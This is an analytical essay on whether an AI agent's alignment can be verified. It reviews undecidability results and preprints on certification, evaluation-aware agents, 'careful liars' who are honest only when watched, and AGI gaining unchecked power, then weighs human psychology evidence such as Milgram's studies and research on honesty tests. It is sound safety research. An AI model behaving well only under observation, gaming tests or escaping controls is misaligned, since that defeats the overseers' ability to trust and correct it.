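In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No checker can answer such a question correctly for every program. "Will this agent ever tell a lie?" is a question of this kind, if someone can define a lie precisely. Rice's result doesn't apply to questions about the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which a checker can answer by counting.

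Suppose you had a checker that could always determine whether an agent will ever lie. Take any program, and build an agent that runs it silently, lies if the program finishes, and otherwise never lies. Checking this agent would show whether the program stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Turing's theorem is about a checker that must handle every possible program, including programs written to defeat it. Whether anyone can predict a particular agent depends on that agent. A computer that can run any program can also run a calculator, for example, and a calculator is easy to predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes too much when it uses Turing's theorem and a related result by Kurt Gödel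 to argue that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably.

### Certificates that are sound, complete and quick

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims that a checker for certifying an agent's good behaviour can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A checker is *sound* if it never passes a bad agent, *complete* if it never rejects a good one, and *tractable* if it finishes in a reasonable time even for large systems.

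The argument has two parts. The first is that a sound and complete checker can't be quick. For a common type of neural network, no known method checks even simple properties quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a system that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow one. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because they have a limited context window and finite precision. Checking them is extremely slow in the worst case but not impossible. This part of the argument holds up, though a particular network may still be easy to check.

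The second part is that a sound and quick checker can't be complete. A quick checker has time to try only some of the possible inputs, and a good agent and a bad one might give the same answers to all of those. The checker must then pass both agents, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

Agarwal illustrates this with imaginary systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold. A system counts as good if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a checker that tests only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell the good one from the bad one.

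This proof has a gap because the preprint defines a checker as something that receives the system itself, but the proof allows it only to try inputs. A checker that could read the code would see the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Even a checker that could only try inputs could try 0.05, and that single test would settle every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. The preprint's estimate of how many good systems a checker must reject avoids this problem only by choosing the standard after the checker has chosen its tests. A narrower claim about testing from outside still holds. If an agent is so complicated that any input might trigger bad behaviour, no finite set of tests can rule that behaviour out.

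A small experiment in the preprint is also weaker evidence than it looks. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 across a square of inputs, then applied a quick, sound checking method to larger and larger parts of the square. The method certified this bound for parts covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the bound may have been false somewhere in the square. If it did hold throughout, a slower and more exact method could probably have confirmed it for such a small network.

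The preprint ends by advising anyone who claims that a system is safe to say which of the three properties they have given up and which situations the claim covers. This is sensible whether or not one accepts the proofs. But even without the limits set by the theorems, nobody could prove that an agent with social motives treats people kindly, because a proof needs an exact definition of that standard and nobody has one.

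### When the agent changes itself

An agent may keep learning after it has been certified. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another preprint without peer review, examines whether the certificate would still be valid. It describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no checker can tell for every program whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof is correct, and applies Rice's theorem to a new property, "keeps the same safety status when modified".

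He then concludes that even if we already know a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the answer to the input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that is given a safe program can therefore always answer correctly that it will be unsafe after the change. In this example, the only question that no algorithm can decide is whether the program was safe to begin with. There may well be other modification rules for which no algorithm can decide whether a safe program will stay safe, but he would need a different proof to show it.

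He also accepts that his theorem need not apply to an agent restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. This exception matters for brain-like AGI because ordinary learning is much more limited than rewriting one's own program at will. If one known rule adjusts the strengths of connections in a fixed structure, designers might be able to prove that certain properties never change. An AGI that edited its own code, which Byrnes considers possible, would be harder to verify.

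In practice, checking also takes time. If an agent keeps working while people check its latest version, it acts without a certificate until they finish. Designers could make it stop and wait after each change, which is reasonable for a system that gets an update twice a year. But an agent with continual learning changes with every conversation, so it would spend most of its time either waiting or acting without a certificate.

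Designers might use a second AGI to check the first. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the second would need a third to check it, and so on, so the one at the top would always be uncertified. This is a good argument that the method cannot provide a guarantee, but not that designers should do without a supervisor. A supervisor that catches most problems makes harm less likely, even if nobody can prove that it will catch them all.

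### Agents built so that proof is possible

In 1994 Intel discovered that its Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly, and the recall cost the company 475 million dollars. No one could test a chip on every pair of numbers it might divide. Intel turned to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the engineers were checking particular circuits they had designed themselves.

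Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Scientific Reports, 2025). They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, but argue that designers could start with parts that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Designers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way.

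The paper's central requirement is that the system must always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers meets this requirement because it performs a fixed amount of calculation and then gives an output. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs, but in practice there are too many even for short messages. A message of 38 characters takes up 304 bits, and 2^304 is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

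Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a filter, a second program called the judge, which checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that everything the system produces has the judge's approval. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For a social agent, the judge would have to recognise cruelty, manipulation and well-meant harm, so it would need much of the social understanding that designers hoped to give the agent. It might also approve a hundred messages individually without detecting that together they persuade someone to give away their savings.

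The guarantee can also fail when designers put the network in a loop. An AI agent typically runs the same network repeatedly, using each output to decide what to do next, and this loop might never end. One remedy in the paper is a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. Another is a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The counter works whatever the agent's motives are, but the penalty works only if the agent actually chooses its actions by weighing the penalty against the reward, which nobody can assume when its motives are learned.

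Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that a proof about one finite machine doesn't apply to all the others. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can certify a property across every possible finite configuration of hardware. But people who release one agent on known computers don't need such a certificate. They would need something like it only if the agent could rebuild itself without limit, which is a good reason to prevent it from doing so.

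So verifiable designs are possible, but Melo and colleagues add that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. Halting only means that a checker could decide, given enough time, whether the system is aligned. In Byrnes's proposal, engineers could probably prove things about the machinery around a social-instinct AGI, such as the counter that stops it or the switch that limits which devices it can reach. Proving things about its motives would be harder, because the plan depends on letting them develop through open-ended experience. A designer who restricted that experience enough to make proof easy might get an agent that never learned to care about anyone.

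### Different motives that pass the same test

Suppose testers run a simulated robot on 1,000 layouts where it has to cross a bridge over lava, and every bridge has blue guardrails. At least three kinds of robot would pass. The first avoids lava wherever it is. The second finds its way by the guardrails and would be lost without them. The third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and has learned to follow the safe path where there are guardrails and take a dangerous shortcut where there are none. After release, half the bridges have no guardrails, and only the first robot is safe on them.

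The example comes from Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, also a preprint without peer review. He uses it to explain non-identifiability, the condition in which several different motives fit all the available evidence equally well. His definitions can be put in terms of motives. Each motive determines how likely the agent is to act in one way or another in every situation, so it also gives a probability to every record that a test might produce. Two motives are indistinguishable under a test if

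*P(record | motive A) = P(record | motive B), for every possible record*

A motive is verifiable under the test if no other motive matches it in this way.

The theorem assumes that the test observes only finitely many situations, that some possible agents can respond to signals correlated with being in the test, and that two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout the test but to different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can reveal which of the two motives an agent has. The analyst has only the test record to work with, and any given record is as likely under one motive as under the other. Repeating the same test any number of times doesn't help.

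This proof is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that there is a pair of motives the test can't separate. Santos-Grueiro says he isn't offering a universal impossibility result. The proof doesn't need the agent to respond to signs of a test, but such responses make it more plausible that these pairs exist. He counts an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with the test, such as the blue guardrails, whereas most researchers use the term for a model that recognises it is being tested. To prove that agents that fit his definition are possible, he trained a small language model whose behaviour depended on signs of evaluation.

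Passing a test can still make it more likely that an agent is honest. In an invented example, developers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that their agent is honest, a 40% chance that it lies carelessly and a 10% chance that it lies only when nobody could find out. Their test always catches careless liars. When the agent passes, they can rule out careless lying, so the chance that it is honest rises to 50/60, or about 83%. The chance that it is a careful liar also rises, from 10% to about 17%.

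The test was worth running, but it left honesty five times as likely as careful lying, the same as before. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the agent is well motivated, divided by its probability if the agent is not. When the only alternative is careful lying, this ratio is exactly 1, so a thousand more passes would leave the developers 83% confident that the agent is honest. To become more confident, they would need a test in which a careful liar would behave differently from an honest agent.

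They could also make the test harder to tell apart from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between the two:

*V ≤ √(2I)*

Here *I* is how much information, in bits, the agent's observations give it about whether it is in the test, and *V* is the largest possible difference between the test and ordinary use in how often the agent does any particular thing. The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to be in either setting. If *I* is 0.005 bits, an act of any kind can be at most 10 percentage points more common in ordinary use than in the test. If *I* is 0.5 bits or more, the formula sets no limit on the difference.

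This result is encouraging for everyday conduct, because testers can imitate ordinary use quite well, but it helps less with the worst dangers. A difference of 10 percentage points matters far more if the act is a coup than if it is a rude remark. And *I* includes everything the agent can observe, such as whether it really controls a power grid. Testers can hide that a conversation is a test, but they can't safely give an agent real power over people to see what it does.

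### Why complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough

If testers could watch an agent in every situation, they might expect its motives to become clear. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that they wouldn't. Their paper is about working out what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent that doesn't always choose well. They imagine an observer who already knows exactly what a person will do in every state of some environment. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into a reward function, meaning what the person wants, and a *planner*, meaning the way the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included:

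*planner(reward) = behaviour*

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The most obvious is one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. So an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot use the behaviour to narrow down the reward.

The obvious response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Suppose an agent tells people the truth, apart from a few slips. The natural explanation is that it values honesty and sometimes makes mistakes, but others fit the same behaviour. The agent might want nothing and act purely by reflex. It might want, at each moment, to do exactly what it is doing, even when it slips. Or it might hate honesty and be so bad at getting what it wants that it nearly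 always does the opposite.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that the reflex explanation and the moment-by-moment explanation are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a short program can construct either of them from the behaviour itself. It also proves that the explanation that an agent hates honesty and chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that it values honesty and chooses well. Reversing both what the agent wants and how it chooses turns one explanation into the other and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a sufficiently odd one could make any explanation look short.

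The paper also argues that the explanation people would find natural is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper offers this only as a conjecture. Even without it, the result about reversed motives shows that we can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent loves honesty or hates it.

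This matters for safety because testers will see only a tiny part of an AGI's behaviour and will use its apparent motives to guess the rest. The observer in the paper can already predict everything the person will do in that environment, and is uncertain only about why they do it. Testers who knew that much about an AGI would not need to know its motives.

Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer can still learn a great deal from behaviour by adding the right *normative assumptions*, such as what a person is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue no amount of observation could have supplied. Designers of an AGI have an advantage because they wrote the learning algorithm and so already know something about the planner, and they may learn more by looking inside the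 trained agent. But they will be tempted to use the assumptions that work for people, and those could mislead them about a machine.

### Arvan's argument and the problem of induction

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that ambiguity of this kind makes AI alignment impossible. He presents the argument for general readers in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion piece in Scientific American. He says that the proof is in a peer-reviewed paper he published in the journal AI & Society.

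Arvan argues that the number of things a language model could learn is, for all practical purposes, infinite. It could learn to tell people the truth, or it could learn to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that whenever lying serves its goals. Everything the model does before that date fits both possibilities. Infinitely many other misaligned possibilities would fit equally well, so no test can show that the model has learned the right one. He thinks examining the model's inner workings doesn't help, because that also yields only finite evidence. He concludes that safety researchers are attempting the impossible, and that we would probably find out that a model was misaligned only after it had done harm.

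But the same reasoning applies to everything we learn from experience. All our experience of eating bread fits the theory that bread is nourishing, and also the theory that it is nourishing until next January and poisonous afterwards. There are infinitely many theories like the second one, yet people are right to keep eating bread. The date Arvan used has now passed, but his argument works just as well with a later one.

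How much we should worry about the alternatives depends on their total probability, which can be very small even if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.5% to an agent turning against people on its first day of use, 0.25% to the second day, 0.125% to the third, and so on forever. The total is 1%. After ten days without trouble, infinitely many possible dates remain, but their probabilities add up to only about 0.001%, so we have much less reason to worry.

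Arvan could reply that bread doesn't adapt to our tests, whereas training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that only looks good. I think this is the best defence of his position, but it makes the argument depend on which possibilities training is likely to produce, rather than on there being infinitely many of them.

Training is very unlikely to produce a rule that changes the agent's behaviour at midnight on a particular date, because nothing would reward it. It could much more easily produce the rule "be honest whenever somebody might find out", as in Byrnes's example of the agent that wants Hugh's approval. This rule is more worrying than all the date-based rules together. If we initially give it a probability of 1%, the probability stays at about 1% after ten days without trouble, or even ten thousand, provided that somebody might have found out on every one of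 those days.

Preferring simple explanations won't settle which motive an agent has either, because "wants people's approval" is at least as simple as "wants to be honest". Judging which is more likely would require a theory of what motives a given reward and upbringing tend to produce, and Byrnes is still looking for one.

Gumbau Mezquita proves something close to Arvan's claim but interprets it more cautiously. He describes an evolving system that passes every test at every stage and always fails on the first case beyond the tests. Such a system is logically possible for any finite set of tests. He does not claim that one is likely to arise by accident, and he says that whether a particular system ever behaves like this is an empirical question.

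Arvan's own remedy also depends on the kind of inference he rejects. He thinks we can make AI behave well enough only the way we do with people, by using police, armies and social pressure to reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But any evidence that deterrence works on an AI would be finite too. It would fit both the theory that the AI responds to threats and the theory that it responds to them only until it is strong enough to ignore them. If finite evidence can never justify a prediction about an AI, it can't justify the prediction that deterrence will keep working.

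Passing a test doesn't prove how an agent will behave in situations the test left out, but it can be strong evidence. Nobody can prove that an airline pilot will never crash a plane on purpose, but passengers have excellent reasons to expect that theirs won't, because a great many pilots have had the chance and almost none have done it. No AGI has ever had power over people, so there is no such record for AGI, and the nearest substitute is the record of humans who have had that power.

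## What human beings show about predicting social motives

Psychologists have spent about a century trying to predict how ordinary people will treat each other, though few people have ever held the power that an AGI might hold. People are also the only existing agents with the drives Byrnes wants to copy. Designers of a brain-like AGI would have some advantages over psychologists, since they could read its code and rerun its training, but they would lack the experience psychologists have from spending their lives among the agents they study.

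### Averages and single acts

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, children marked their own answers, which the researchers had secretly copied. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported an average correlation of only about 0.23 between different kinds of test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A child who altered his answers was only slightly more likely than his classmates to keep a coin that wasn't his.

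Roger Burton reanalysed the results in 1963 and found signs of a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. Such a tendency is easier to see in averages, because the accidents of a particular day cancel out. If any two tests correlate at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of another *k* tests at

*kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

If single tests correlate with each other at *r* = 0.23, the averages of two sets of ten tests correlate at 0.75, so a child who cheats more than others on ten tests will probably cheat more on the next ten.

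William Fleeson defended the idea of personality in a similar way. He asked people to rate their recent behaviour several times a day, and found in 2001 that each person's average over one stretch of days closely matched their average over another. *How Stable, Really?* describes his later work with Patrick Gallagher, in which each person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people differed from one another. People's scores on personality questionnaires still predicted their typical behaviour. Because people rated their own behaviour, the results are better evidence about how talkative someone is than about whether they steal.

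An employer choosing a cashier mostly cares about the average. Someone deciding whether to let an AGI run a power grid has to worry about a single terrible act, and averages are much less help with that. The average of *k* tests correlates with one new act at

*r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))*

For the children Hartshorne and May studied, a child's average over ten tests would correlate at about 0.42 with the next act. More tests would raise the correlation a little, but never above the square root of *r*, which is 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it accounts for, so even perfect knowledge of every child's average honesty would leave 77% of the differences in the next act unexplained.

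The figure of 0.23 describes children in the 1920s and has no bearing on machines. An AGI might be far more consistent, because it wouldn't get tired or bored. But the formulas apply to any agent, so testers must measure how consistent the agent is before they use its average to predict what it will do next.

### Small changes in circumstances

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, showed that a small change in circumstances can change how people act. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some heard that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

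Five of the eight students with time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

About half of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a stranger whom two religious men have passed by. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those speaking on a different topic. Darley and Batson said the topic made no significant difference. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the results suggested an effect and that the sample was too small to rule one out. He was right, and the experiment is much better evidence that hurry affects helping than that moral reflection has no effect on it.

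In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man as someone who might have needed help. Many had not realised this as they passed him. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, and Darley and Batson think they had felt torn between the man and the experimenter waiting for them. A student who cared about strangers could fail to help for either reason.

The students' answers to questionnaires about their religion predicted how they helped, but not whether they helped. Some of the 16 helpers refused to leave and wanted to take the man for coffee or tell him about Christ, even after he said he had taken his medicine and only needed rest. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this.

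An AGI with real sympathy could overlook someone in distress while concentrating on a task, or force help on someone who had declined it, like the agent that imposed a drug on an unwilling patient. Establishing that the AGI cares about people would not rule out either mistake.

### An outcome that experts did not foresee

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter ordered them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. Milgram described the procedure to a group of psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to 450 volts. In his first published experiment, 26 of 40 men did.

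The proportion depended heavily on how the experiment was set up. It fell to about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to 10% when the volunteer saw two others refuse to go on.

Other researchers have found similar obedience. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his version at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar experiment by Milgram. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 people pressed all ten buttons on a shorter version of the machine.

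The meaning of the obedience is less certain. Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 analysis, she and her colleagues reported that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The volunteers' doubt is a human case of evaluation awareness. It accounts for some of the gap between the psychiatrists' forecast and the result, since the psychiatrists were presumably imagining people who believed they were hurting someone.

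Still, it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between one in a thousand and two in three. The psychiatrists had professional training and the advantage of predicting other humans, yet they were badly wrong about a situation they had never seen. Burger could make a much better forecast because Milgram had already run the experiment. Anyone predicting how an AGI would behave in a position no AGI has held before would, like the psychiatrists, have no such earlier result to use.

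### Picking out trustworthy people

Employers have tried to get round this problem by screening applicants for honesty. Many use integrity tests, questionnaires about theft, rule-breaking and related traits. Deniz Ones and colleagues (1993) combined 665 results covering more than half a million data points, and estimated that scores correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. They concluded that the tests also predict theft and other misconduct.

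Much of that evidence came from companies that sell the tests. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) kept only the 104 studies that met professional standards for checking a test, and found a correlation of 0.15 between test scores and job performance. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues replied that the review had excluded much relevant evidence.

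Test scores correlated at 0.42 with the misconduct employees admitted to, but only at 0.15 with the misconduct in their employers' records. Records omit thefts that nobody notices, so 0.15 may be too low. The 0.42 may be too high, because people who admit bad behaviour on the test will probably also admit it later. If half of a workforce eventually stole something, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that about 42% of those in the better-scoring half stole, compared with about 58% of the rest. That difference is useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is a weak basis for predicting what any one of them will do.

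Security agencies also use the polygraph, a machine that records breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2003 and concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents do much better than chance but are far from perfect. They illustrated the problem with screening using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would let eight of the spies pass.

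In the stricter version, 84% of innocent employees and 20% of spies pass, so a pass is 4.2 times as likely from an innocent employee as from a spy. This is useful evidence, but most of the confidence in someone who passes comes from the low base rate of spies, which is one employee in a thousand. Nobody knows the equivalent base rate for AGIs. A developer who started with even odds that an agent was well motivated, and had an equally good test, would be about 81% confident after a pass.

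The calculation also assumes that spies don't learn to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations during the years he was selling secrets to Moscow. An AGI could prepare much more thoroughly than Ames if its training data included the research on how people test AGIs.

### How much people differ

Some people seem to have very little concern for others. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, deceit and lack of remorse, often combined with antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

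Estimates of how common psychopathy is varied with the measure used and the kind of people sampled. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (which trained raters score from an interview and records) and its variants gave 1.2%, while other methods gave 5.4%. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis took account of who was in each sample. The figure was 1.9% among members of the community, 8.1% among students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, though the last number comes from only three studies.

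A later survey, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), gave a lower figure of around 0.55%. It applied six definitions of psychopathy to personality questionnaires from 682 people. Psychology students had recruited these people from among their relatives and friends, so the sample may have left out some of the people others avoid.

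Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme form of ordinary personality with no natural boundary, so its prevalence depends partly on where researchers draw the line. This makes "as trustworthy as a human" a vague target for designers, and also a low one. If a method of training AGIs produced callous agents as often as human reproduction does, each new agent could have anywhere from about a one in 200 to a one in 20 chance of being callous. Parents accept a risk of that size because one callous child can do only limited harm.

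Twins provide some evidence about where these differences come from. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, the share of the differences that comes from genes is roughly

*2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)*

J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues (1986) gave questionnaires on altruism to 573 pairs of adult twins. Scores correlated at 0.53 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, which implies that genes account for 56% of the variation. Genes seem to account for less of the variation in a single decision with real money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2008) had Swedish and American twins play a game in which one player can entrust money to another, and attributed between 10 and 20% of the differences in their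 behaviour to genes.

A genetic share describes differences within a particular group of people, so it can't be used to estimate how much of an AGI's character would come from its reward function. The correlation between identical twins is more informative. If genes fix the innate drives, identical twins have the same drives, and most also grow up in the same home at the same time. Yet their altruism scores correlate at only about 0.5. Some of the remaining difference is measurement error, since people don't answer a questionnaire the same way twice. The rest suggests that small differences in experience, or in how the brain happens to develop, can make people with the same drives differ in altruism. Training a brain-like AGI twice on the same reward function might therefore produce two different characters.

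### What early deprivation changed

Twin studies mostly cover people from ordinary homes, so they reveal little about the effects of a very bad upbringing. Researchers can't ethically subject children to one, but children in Romanian orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu's government had too little food, poor hygiene and almost no personal attention. After the government fell in 1989, British families adopted some of these children, and researchers have followed them ever since.

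*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) compared 165 of the Romanian adoptees with 52 children adopted within the UK. The researchers assessed them at 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had much higher rates of autistic symptoms, inattention and overactivity, and these lasted into adulthood. Many were also too friendly with strangers and unaware of social boundaries. Growing up in loving families did not remove these problems, although only one adoption broke down.

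It was hard to predict one outcome from another. Low IQ was common among the more deprived children at age 6 but had largely disappeared by adulthood. Emotional problems emerged later. The groups were practically the same at age 6, and the adoptees' own ratings still showed no significant difference at 15, but by their early twenties the more deprived group had three to four times as many emotional problems as the others. About a fifth of the more deprived group had no problems at any age.

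These results are stronger evidence of cause and effect than most studies of childhood provide. *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a discussion of research methods, points out that the children had entered the institutions very young and that almost none left until the regime fell. So those who stayed longest had not stayed because they were already troubled. But nobody can separate the effects of lacking affection from those of hunger and dirt, or the effects of how long the deprivation lasted from those of the child's age when it happened. The discussion also questions whether the results apply to milder neglect.

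The sudden change at about six months is more relevant to AGI than the exact period, which has no particular meaning for a machine. If designers removed a little social experience from an AGI's training and saw no effect, they might wrongly conclude that they could safely remove more. The adoptees' emotional problems became obvious only once they had to live as adults. Similarly, designers might test an agent for a long time without seeing a weakness left by its early training.

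Most of these problems have little to do with whether someone is kind. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, looked at kindness more directly in the same group. They measured callousness with a questionnaire, counted roughly the top fifth as high, and checked which of the adolescents had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, theft and similar behaviour. According to the parents' ratings, 19 of the 22 most callous adolescents did not have it. (The paper's text gives 25 of 27, which doesn't match its own table.)

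Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective homes may have kept the adolescents' callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, the same adolescents might behave worse without that protection. However, only seven of them had conduct disorder, so the study could easily have missed a real link between callousness and conduct.

It also leaves open whether deprivation made anyone callous, since the most callous adolescents had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) offers better evidence, from a randomised trial. Among 12-year-olds who had suffered severe early deprivation, good foster care reduced callousness in boys. This supports Byrnes's view that life experience affects which motives develop from the innate drives. It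 also gives designers a reason to worry about an agent that has the right drives but has never had anyone look after it.

### Power over other people

The largest gap in the human evidence is about people whom nobody can stop. History's many tyrants mostly wanted power and fought to get it, so their behaviour doesn't show what power would do to someone else. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

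In the dictator game, one player decides how to split some money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give some away, which looks like kindness. John List (2007) changed the options. When players could only give, about 70% of them did. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, about 35% gave, and when they could take up to five dollars, only about 10% did. The players were presumably just as kind in each version, but once they could take money, giving nothing no longer looked like the meanest option.

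Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) studied power more directly. Leaders in their games decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own earnings by reducing the group's total. In a first study of 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options. In a second study of 240 people, those who had scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to test an agent's honesty before giving it authority.

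Other experiments give more reason for hope. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. Byrnes's hope that an agent could take lasting pride in its honesty depends on the agent resembling the second group. These experiments used different measures of character and different kinds of power, so they don't settle whether good character lasts when people gain power.

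All of these experiments involve small sums, and the participants held power briefly under rules that researchers had written. Taking the money was allowed, so some players may have seen it as the point of the game. Nobody could imprison a critic or rewrite the rules. If people abuse even this much power, that is a reason to expect them to abuse greater power. But good behaviour in the laboratory is only weak evidence of how someone would behave if they could rule a country for life.

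Ray Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) studied unpaid parking fines among United Nations diplomats in New York, a setting closer to ordinary life. Until 2002, diplomats could ignore the fines because the city had no way to make them pay. Diplomats from countries with more corruption left far more fines unpaid, while those from Norway and Sweden left none. In 2002 the city gained the right to confiscate diplomats' number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

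Some diplomats parked legally for years when nobody could punish them, which supports Byrnes's optimist, though illegal parking is a small temptation. Most violations stopped once penalties began in 2002. Someone who had watched the diplomats only after that would have struggled to tell which of them parked legally only because of the penalty. An AGI that people can still switch off is in a similar position, and its good behaviour could come from either kind of motive.

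### Why societies trust people without a guarantee

Parents who hire a babysitter and passengers who board a plane trust people whose conduct nobody can guarantee. That is a good reason not to demand proof of how an AGI will behave. But people's trust in each other depends on more than evidence about character, and some of what it depends on would be missing with an AGI.

This depends partly on people being roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. He thought this made life without government dangerous, but it also means that nobody can dominate everyone else alone. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey, and he eventually dies. An AGI that could do the work of soldiers and officials itself would not need anyone's cooperation, and it would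 not grow old.

People can also usually stop someone who behaves badly. A bank can dismiss a dishonest cashier and get most of its money back. Ordinary life is possible despite Hartshorne and May's low correlations because a society can tolerate many unpredictable acts if it can repair the damage from each. Developers could reproduce some of this protection by limiting what an agent can reach and keeping the ability to shut it down. Trust in the agent would then depend on those controls, and developers would have to justify it again before removing them.

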